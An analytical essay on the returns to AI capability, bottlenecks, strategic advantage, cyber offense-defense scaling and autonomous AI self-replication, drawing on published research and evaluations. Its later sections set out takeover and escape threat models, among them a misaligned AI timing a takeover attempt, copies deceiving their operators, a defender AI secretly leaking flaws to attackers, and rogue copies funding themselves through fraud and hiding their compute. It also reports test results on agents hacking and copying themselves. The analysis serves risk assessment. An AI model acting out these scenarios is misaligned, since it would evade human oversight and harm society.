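Intelligence provides more than foresight, and even perfect foresight would not make a medical trial run faster. The returns to intelligence are the extra real-world effect an AI system can have when its capability rises and everything else stays the same. For the worst achievable harm, they are the rise in H(c, a, d, t) when capability c increases and access a, defences d and time t do not change.

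An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people should apply this idea from economics to very capable AI and ask which other things become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. Returns are diminishing if each further rise in capability adds less than the one before, even if the total is still rising.

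### The bottleneck formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same is true of projects. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for experiments or deliveries, and the thinking becomes s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

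1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If waiting takes half of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking doubles its speed. If waiting takes a fifth of the time, the project becomes 3.6 times as fast with tenfold faster thinking and five times as fast with infinitely fast thinking. In general, if waiting takes a fraction f of the original time, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/f, so a tenfold gain is possible only if waiting takes no more than a tenth of that time.

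This is the earlier sum of physical time and thinking time rewritten as a ratio, so it also assumes that the project keeps the same steps. It describes only one project at a time, and a thousand laboratories that each spend half their time waiting still produce a thousand times as many results as one. It also measures only speed, so it doesn't cover problems that nobody could previously solve.

### The case for diminishing returns

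*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from AI research to its effects into stages. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn those into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly restructure around them. The essay argues that better models speed up mainly the first stage.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, because the rest of the factory stayed as it was. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI seems to face similar delays. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

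AI systems also learn more slowly when their mistakes have real consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because cars cannot safely learn from millions of crashes. Test results can also mislead. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to use, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

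Narayanan and Kapoor think that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid, and that people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. AI has since roughly matched professional forecasters, which is consistent with their prediction, but a meaningful AI lead would contradict it. On persuasion, they note that test participants seldom have much at stake. In one test, the most a participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

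The site AI as Normal Technology argued in September 2025 that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan repeated this in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), citing clinical trials that need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said that AI will end up doing any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify in advance.

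Amodei is far more optimistic about AI's effects, yet his list of obstacles is similar. Cells, machines and people can respond only so fast. Sometimes the necessary data does not exist, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits rule out many shortcuts, and the laws of physics make others impossible. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

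An older argument, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, starts from the history of computing. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life. People value computing only for what they can do with it, and each doubling seems to add less to their health or happiness than the increase in power would suggest.

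The post also uses chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker one. Chess programs gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing better AI is like this, with the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence I, then

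dI/dt ∝ log I

and intelligence grows roughly as t log t, barely faster than a straight line. The post calls such diminishing returns very plausible, though not certain.

The comparison with computing is weaker than it looks because most of those ten billion extra units of computing power went into machines that followed instructions people had written. The history is therefore better evidence about the returns to fast arithmetic than about the returns to intelligence. Happiness is also a poor guide to the worst case. Over the same period, the largest loss that bad software could cause rose from almost nothing to the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, partly because people came to depend on computers.

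### Why returns might stay high

Extra intelligence helps much more in some fields than in others. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. People in the successful professions tend to repeat similar tasks and get quick, clear feedback, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right. The comparison is about experience, but an AI in training also needs to know when it has made a mistake.

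Amodei expects extra intelligence to achieve a lot in biology, despite the field's slow experiments and messy data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a way to edit genes or read them cheaply, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or patience. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

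His estimate is a guess, and a discovery is still a long way from an approved medicine. But no experiment required the quarter-century delay in the CRISPR example, so it counts as thinking time in the bottleneck formula. At the time, it probably looked like the ordinary pace of biology.

Better thinking can also reduce f, for instance by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. If a project is half waiting, and a redesign cuts the waiting by three-quarters, the maximum gain rises from twofold to eightfold. Amodei therefore expects bottlenecks to limit intelligence at first, but expects it to find ways around more of them over time. The electric factory supports this, since the redesign did eventually work. But it doesn't show whether AI would need another 40 years, because much of the delay came from people having to learn a new way to work.

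Several writers think the slow start is misleading. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. AI might work out a better factory layout, which no generator ever did. Amodei's later essay about risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI and, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, says that AI that builds its own successor is perhaps one or two years away. Even then, the time needed to train and test each new generation would limit the pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that progress cannot accelerate towards infinite speed unless the time for each round falls rapidly towards zero. Slower growth that is still faster than exponential remains possible.

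The outcome of a conflict depends on how capable each side is compared with the other, which changes the meaning of the chess example. An Elo lead of 400 points gives odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives about 100 to 1, so a steady gain in points multiplies the odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same. Under the contest formula, if one side's strength doubles at a steady rate while the other's stays the same, its odds of winning likewise grow exponentially and its Elo rating rises in a straight line. The Princeton graph therefore shows constant returns to each doubling of computing power, even though the returns to each extra unit diminish.

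Much better planning does not help an army that has no fuel. But a company that thinks 10% better than its rival may take most of the market, even if its products are only slightly better for customers. Extra intelligence can therefore shift power a lot while benefiting society only a little.

### Mathematics, cryptography and software in 2026

Extra intelligence has had a very large effect in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Checking a major proof usually takes months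 (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Only four months earlier, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" behind great discoveries, with a few exceptions in narrow areas. The Riemann proof makes that judgement look badly out of date. It fits much better with his claim that AI is best at tasks whose results someone can verify. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, since there are no samples to grow or customers to persuade, so f is close to zero and faster or better thinking turns almost directly into results.

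Cryptography shares most of these features. A computer can check a forged digital signature in a fraction of a second, so an AI can test a huge number of ideas for forging one and learn from every failure. Unlike a theorem, a method that worked against a widely used system would have practical effects, because banks, governments and software companies rely on such signatures to decide whom to trust.

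*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind the proof will work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works. Some parts of AI research are easy to test, such as whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to score decisions such as which question is worth a costly experiment.

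Software development shows what happens when thinking is only part of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The effects of all the tools together shrank at each step towards a finished product:

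| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the data don't show which.

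To explain the pattern, they estimated how easily AI's output can replace human work at the next stage, such as review. The elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two cannot replace each other at all, came out at 0.25. With equal weights on AI's output A and human effort B, each set to 1 at the start, this gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½B⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A becomes infinite and B stays at 1, output rises by only 26%. The bottleneck formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so the same change would double output. By this estimate, software is harder to speed up than a project that spends half its time waiting.

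Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work of programming, and that the rest consists of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Doing that third instantly would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. Over about two years, his team found, AI agents became much more accurate, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent fails unpredictably three times in ten, somebody still needs to check everything it does.

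The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, and these gaps could matter. AI may also take over more of the reviewing, which would raise the limit. But the study is good evidence that a very large gain at one stage can produce only a modest gain at the end, even in the industry that has adopted AI fastest.

### Whether the same limits apply to harm

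Makers of malicious software can skip many of the stages that held back the developers on GitHub. They don't need customers who like the software, a regulator's approval or ten years of maintenance. If it crashes on half the computers it reaches, it may still do most of the damage they wanted. Suppose a criminal spends nine-tenths of an attack finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. Doing that part instantly would make the attack ten times as fast, compared with 1.5 times for Narayanan's programmer.

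Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case against extreme misuse risk depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on how well society prepares.

Some of Amodei's limits do carry over, though often in a weaker form:

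| Limit | Developing a medicine | Causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the outside world | Trials take years | Software attacks take little time, but cells grow no faster for a terrorist |
| Need for data | Clear measurements are scarce | An attacker can often rehearse on a copy of the software, but can hardly rehearse a pandemic |
| Complexity | The drug must help without hurting | Many different kinds of damage may be good enough |
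| Laws and customs | The developer has to follow them | The attacker can ignore them but has to avoid getting caught |
| Physical laws | No exceptions | No exceptions |

Of the limits in the table, laws and customs probably make the largest difference. Amodei lists them on the assumption that a well-behaved AI would respect them, and notes that an AI that did not would be a different kind of danger. Ignoring laws and customs removes obstacles, but the need for secrecy adds some back. A drug company can hire hundreds of specialists and ask them openly why an experiment failed, whereas a group making a biological weapon has to keep its failures to itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such a group also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that instructions alone do not provide. They would strengthen these bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

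Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about computer security, where automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they ended up helping defenders, who could run them on their own systems and fix what they found. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading websites. They also expect attackers who use AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

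Defence, unlike attack, has to go through the slow stages of adoption. If criminals need 30 days to exploit a newly announced software flaw and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the hospital still takes 60, it is exposed for 59 days, even if the software company used equally good AI to write the fix within an hour.

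## From one capable system to an advantage over whole societies

A criminal who breaks into a hospital has beaten one slow defender. To do comparable harm to a whole society, an AI system would have to beat many defenders at once, including governments with their own AI, or find an attack that few of them can stop.

### Major and decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds a lower level, the "major strategic advantage", large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. Ten million is about an eightieth of the 800 million people in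 Grey and Segerie's definition.

The lower level is useful because the higher one leaves out some obvious disasters. An AI that destroyed civilisation along with the computers it ran on would never have had a decisive advantage, because it would not survive to dominate anything. So when harm is measured in deaths, H can get close to its maximum without any system being able to rule the world.

The distinction also affects when a misaligned AI might act. It might not wait until it was almost sure to win, because, as Sotala points out, waiting is risky if there are rival AIs. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year if no rival had taken over by then, but there is an 80% chance that one will. Waiting gives it only an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4), so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds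 of millions of people and leave the survivors' institutions less able to stop the next attempt.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities that are enough to cause a catastrophe, and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. AI could gain them at any point between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence. A system that was superb at designing pathogens would be very dangerous even if it could not do many ordinary jobs. The argument therefore holds even if, as critics often object, intelligence is not a single quantity and no machine will be better than people at everything.

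Crucial capabilities probably raise H earlier for misuse than for a misaligned system acting alone, because people who misuse a system can supply what it lacks, such as a laboratory. These capabilities are also more likely to provide a major advantage than a decisive one, because ruling the world would take many different skills.

### Defeat by numbers

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists several ways AI could gain a decisive advantage. Machines might design faster or more intelligent machines, in a cycle that people cannot keep up with. Companies might gradually hand over so many jobs to AI that it ends up running most of society. Or someone might discover how to build general AI when the world already has enough computers to run millions of copies, a situation called a "hardware overhang".

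In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that numbers like these could be enough without superintelligence. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained the system could run a huge number of copies on the same machines. If training takes C arithmetic operations, each copy needs r operations per second, and a year has Y seconds (about 3.15 × 10⁷), then the number of copies that could run for a year is

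N = C / (r × Y)

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. With C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴, N is about 317 million. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Some of the assumptions behind this estimate do not fit the AI of 2026.

| Assumption | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
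| One system can do any remote job | Not yet, since abilities remain uneven |
| Training takes 10³⁰ operations | No, real training runs are far smaller |
| A copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second | Probably too high for most tasks |
| The training machines can all run copies | Yes, though usually less efficiently |
| The copies share a goal and cooperate | Unknown |

Company spending gives a rough check on Karnofsky's training figure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If chips cost $2 an hour and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $40 billion would buy about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about a thirty-fifth of Karnofsky's figure, and companies do not spend their whole budget on one model.

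Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so a copy needs between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² operations a second to match that speed. In METR's tests, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work, so a copy needs between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second to keep pace with a human worker. If r is 10¹³ and C is 10²⁷, a generous figure for a model of that time, the formula gives about 3 million copies instead of 317 million.

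Epoch AI got a similar answer without using training compute. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, divided that by the tokens needed for a day of human work, and arrived at 7 million "digital workers". Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks AI could already do, so they were not equivalent to 7 million employees.

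The number has probably grown a lot since. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. If both rates applied to this kind of work, 7 million GPT-5-level workers would become about 270 million in a year, close to Karnofsky's original number. This estimate is very rough, because Epoch AI measured the fall in cost on mathematics, science and games of skill, and companies have used much of the saving to run better models instead of more copies of old ones. Still, Karnofsky's total may be about right even though his training figure is much too high.

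Humans would heavily outnumber even 317 million copies at first. Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies then earning money, renting more chips and finding ways to run more copies on each chip, until there are billions of them. He compares them to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He answers the objection that there would be warning signs by saying that revolutions have those too, and that people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

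The comparison with a revolution also suggests that numbers may not be enough. Large populations often fail to overthrow much smaller governments because they cannot coordinate or have no weapons. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, but a method that caught one of them plotting might catch them all. They would also start on machines that someone else can switch off. Karnofsky expects them to get around this by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them, but this is the most speculative part of his case.

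### Quality against numbers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky put much more weight on how capable a mind is than on how many copies of it there are. Bostrom writes of "cognitive superpowers", which Cold Takes summarises as including hacking software across the world, manipulating people, and inventing weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to defeat any army. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky compared a conflict with superintelligence to the 11th century fighting the 21st.

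A larger group can't solve a problem that is beyond each of its members unless they can divide it up and combine their results. One chimpanzee has no chance of designing a radio, and neither do a billion, but people can do this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The crowd was well organised and made up much of the difference in skill. Kasparov won, but it took four months and he found it exhausting, partly because several strong young players were analysing the position for the other side.

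Fighting can favour numbers even more. The engineer Frederick Lanchester's "square law" applies when every soldier can fire at any enemy. A side's strength is then proportional to the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, so an army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective to match its opponent. The law leaves out surprise, terrain and supply, and describes superintelligence even less well than real armies, but it does show that a larger side can beat one with better individual fighters.

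Yudkowsky's comparison is flawed because the 11th century would lose to the 21st for lack of aircraft, factories and germ theory, not for lack of intelligence. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. An AI would have the same kind of superiority only if it could develop a century's worth of technology before its opponents reacted.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.) describes why some people expect a small lead in AI to become decisive. In their view, once AI does most AI research, the leader pulls further ahead. It then uses its AI to develop weapons such as drone swarms, missile defences, and cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, until it can easily disarm every rival. People who hold what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine" disagree. They expect AI to take over many human tasks, but not to produce any technology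 that lets one country prevail over all the others.

Whether a lead becomes overwhelming depends on whether growth keeps accelerating and whether rivals can steal or copy the leader's methods. If research output doubles every six months, a rival six months behind always has half the leader's output. If the doubling time falls to one month and the rival is still six months behind, the leader has 64 times the rival's output.

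Disarming a nuclear power is harder still. If a rival has 1,000 warheads and the leader can stop 99% of them, ten get through and may destroy ten cities. The leader needs almost perfect success to gain a decisive advantage with little loss to itself, but much less to gain a major one. The argument that superior skill matters is strongest for new methods of attack, such as a weapon nobody else has thought of. Many systems with ordinary skill may be enough to carry out known attacks against many targets.

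### When attackers and defenders both invest more

Defenders will also have better AI. Under the contest formula, equal growth on both sides would leave the odds unchanged, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that total investment can matter as well as the ratio. Its clearest example is "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

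Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. As long as neither side has found all of them, the expected number of zero-days is

S = A × (N − D) / N

If N is 100 and each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker has about 9 usable ones, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number then falls to 9 when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

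They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its forces at a thinly held part of a border, as Germany did when it went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. A defender with enough troops to guard the whole border well leaves no such gap. The pattern appears when defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and covering a point is enough to hold it.

In missile defence, growth on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, about one missile gets through when both sides fire 10, and about ten get through when both fire 100. Interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to block every path. With drone swarms, growth on both sides might help either the attacker or the defender.

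Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work. Protecting everyone from a pathogen would be very hard, but defenders only need to keep the average number of new infections per case below one. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, fully protecting a little over two-thirds of the population is enough, though the difficulty is doing so before the disease has spread.

### Whether equal AI keeps the maximum down

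The prediction is easiest to check in software. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released fixes for 271 security flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that took experts months to find, and that benefit shrinks as flaws become easier to find. Mozilla also acknowledges the danger that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand. The number of flaws, N, would then grow while both sides searched.

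Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. But if one in five fixes never reaches a particular hospital, attackers can still use 20 of the 100 flaws there, even after both sides have found all 100.

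Finding flaws is also the part of defence that AI can most easily do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender often cannot tell whether a change has helped. A bad change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve it. Attackers can simply try out AI security tools, but Bengio and colleagues add that the lack of standard ways to check the tools' quality slows their adoption in critical sectors.

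Direct contests between AI agents have gone better for defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on games in which agents attacked their opponents' computers and protected their own. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the defending agents fixed 54.3% of the flaws across 23 games, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it also kept the service running or prevented every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The games lasted only 15 minutes, which is too short for most attacks with several stages, and real intruders may take weeks. The results are good evidence that attackers do not win automatically, but they may not apply to a patient attacker with many targets.

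The evidence from 2026 is mixed as well. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. Three weeks later the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks used only known weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), which many organisations had failed to fix, so better discovery would not have stopped them.

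Such organisations may suffer most even as the best-defended software improves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't have to be expert hackers, because running many of them at once makes attacks on modest targets worthwhile. Small organisations with old computers then face stronger attackers but cannot use AI defences themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this problem to whole countries that cannot get the best models. Defenders' head start may also be shrinking. The British government's AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download trailed the best ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, although it cautions that this may not hold for the most recent advances.

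This matters for H because a determined attacker can choose the target. Defenders with equal AI might make browsers and banks much safer without lowering H, if the worst remaining attack is through a neglected water company. To lower H, defenders have to improve the weakest places from which an attack could spread or do great damage.

All of this assumes that the defenders' AI is on their side. Karnofsky doubts that competing AI systems would keep one another in check if they had more in common with each other than with people. Suppose attacker and defender each find 50 of a program's 100 flaws, but the defender's AI secretly sends the flaws it finds to the attacker instead of reporting them. The attacker then has about 75 usable flaws, instead of the 25 that would remain if the defender had fixed the ones its AI found.

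## AI copies that keep themselves running

People can usually limit the damage a computer program does by switching it off. If n copies each do damage D per day and people take τ days to stop them, the total damage is about nDτ, so a fast response keeps it small. For example, computers that stayed offline until CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update escaped the 2024 outage.

Autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing power and keeps copies of itself running without human help, could remove that limit. If new copies appear faster than people shut down old ones, the damage continues, and even a low rate of harm can eventually add up to a large total.

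### Why researchers treat replication as a threshold

Programs that copy themselves are not new. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it ten years later. It did surprisingly little harm because security companies and internet address registries worked together to cut it off from its makers, and without new instructions it could do little except spread.

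An AI system might not need orders. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that such a system could also work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, reports that earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. Replication is useful to test for partly because a tester can check whether an agent installs a working copy of itself on a new server, but can hardly check whether it could bring down a government. An agent that cannot keep itself running probably cannot carry out a more ambitious plan alone.

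The strictest tests require a complete copy, which in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes the model's weights, the code around them and the software they need to run. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a lighter kind of copy. Some agents get their character from text files of about 50 kilobytes, so they could spread by copying those files and using a model that someone else runs. These agents would be much easier to copy, but whoever ran the model could cut them off.

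### The growth condition

Suppose copies multiply at a weekly rate g and people remove them at a weekly rate r. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t weeks is

N(t) = N₀ e^((g − r)t)

This table starts with 1,000 copies and sets g at 10%. A copy-week is one copy running for one week.

| | r = 12% | r = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Copies after one year | about 350 | about 2,800 |
| Copies after five years | about 6 | about 181,000 |
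| Total running time, first year | 32,000 copy-weeks | 91,000 copy-weeks |
| Total running time, five years | 50,000 copy-weeks | 9 million copy-weeks |

The small difference in r takes time to matter. The growing population does less than three times as much work as the shrinking one in the first year, but about 180 times as much over five years. Replication therefore adds little to H if the time allowed is a week, but could add a great deal if it is several years.

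If r stays above g, the total running time cannot exceed N₀/(r − g), which is 50,000 copy-weeks here. Defenders can limit the damage without finding every copy quickly, as long as they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear.

The figure of 181,000 holds only if the rates stay constant. In practice, growth would slow as the copies ran out of cheap computers or easy sources of money.

### What sets the two rates

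For copies that pay their way, g depends on how much each one earns beyond its own running costs:

g = (weekly income − weekly running cost) / cost of starting a new copy

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, raises the question of whether an AI could steadily earn enough to rent a suitable chip, which might cost $1 an hour. Suppose it earned $1.50 an hour and a new copy cost $840 to start. It would have $84 a week left after rent, so g would be 10%. If income fell by 20%, to $1.20 an hour, g would fall by 60%, to 4%, which is enough to turn a growing population into a shrinking one in the example above.

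An escaped AI copy may earn little more from honest work than it spends on running itself. If customers can legally rent the same model for about what it costs to run, they have little reason to pay the escaped copy more. To keep replicating, the AI would then have to offer something unusual, make money through crime or steal computing power.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) estimates that AI agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying them, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to a very large population of such agents, and concluded after consulting experts that competent ones could probably hide most of their computers. The paper analyses what capable agents might do and did not test any model. The 5% share is a generous assumption, since the agents would have to compete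 with experienced criminals while banks improved their defences.

The removal rate depends on how easily people can detect the copies and whether computing providers cooperate. Suppose g is 10% a week everywhere, nine hosting companies each remove 20% of their copies a week, and a tenth company removes only 5%. If the copies start evenly spread, the average removal rate is 18.5%, and the total number of copies falls at first. But the copies at the tenth company grow by 5% a week, so they eventually make up nearly all the copies, and the total rises. Long-run growth therefore depends much more on the most lenient company's removal rate than on the initial average.

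When a hosting company is lenient, other companies can sometimes cut it off. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that many spammers used, and worldwide spam fell by well over half almost at once. It recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. Cooperation can therefore raise r suddenly, but defenders may have to keep cooperating for years.

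### What the tests have measured

Britain's AI Security Institute published its RepliBench tests in April 2025. Sid Black and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new computers and keeping the copies running there. They gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. With ten attempts per task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could already set up cloud servers, but struggled to pass identity checks and make their copies last. The researchers concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

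Another team reported in the same period that 11 of 32 AI systems could already copy themselves. The team tested a few longer scenarios, whereas RepliBench tested many separate tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared the two evaluations and rated the evidence on both sides as weak. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as finding money, avoiding detection and obtaining more computing power.

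Tests in 2026 combined more of the steps. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes how Palisade's agents broke into vulnerable computers, copied their own weights across and started working copies that could continue the attack. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports another experiment in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, using ready-made tools for the last step. The chance of completing all three steps was about 37%, so a worm that could simply retry would need fewer than three attempts on average for each new copy. However, failed attempts could alert defenders, and some computers might resist every attempt.

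Zhou and Freeman asked whether replicating AI could run without a data centre. They split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) across 15 cheap television boxes. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that it ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it would take three days to produce 100,000 tokens, the fewest that GPT-5 used to do an hour of human work in METR's tests.

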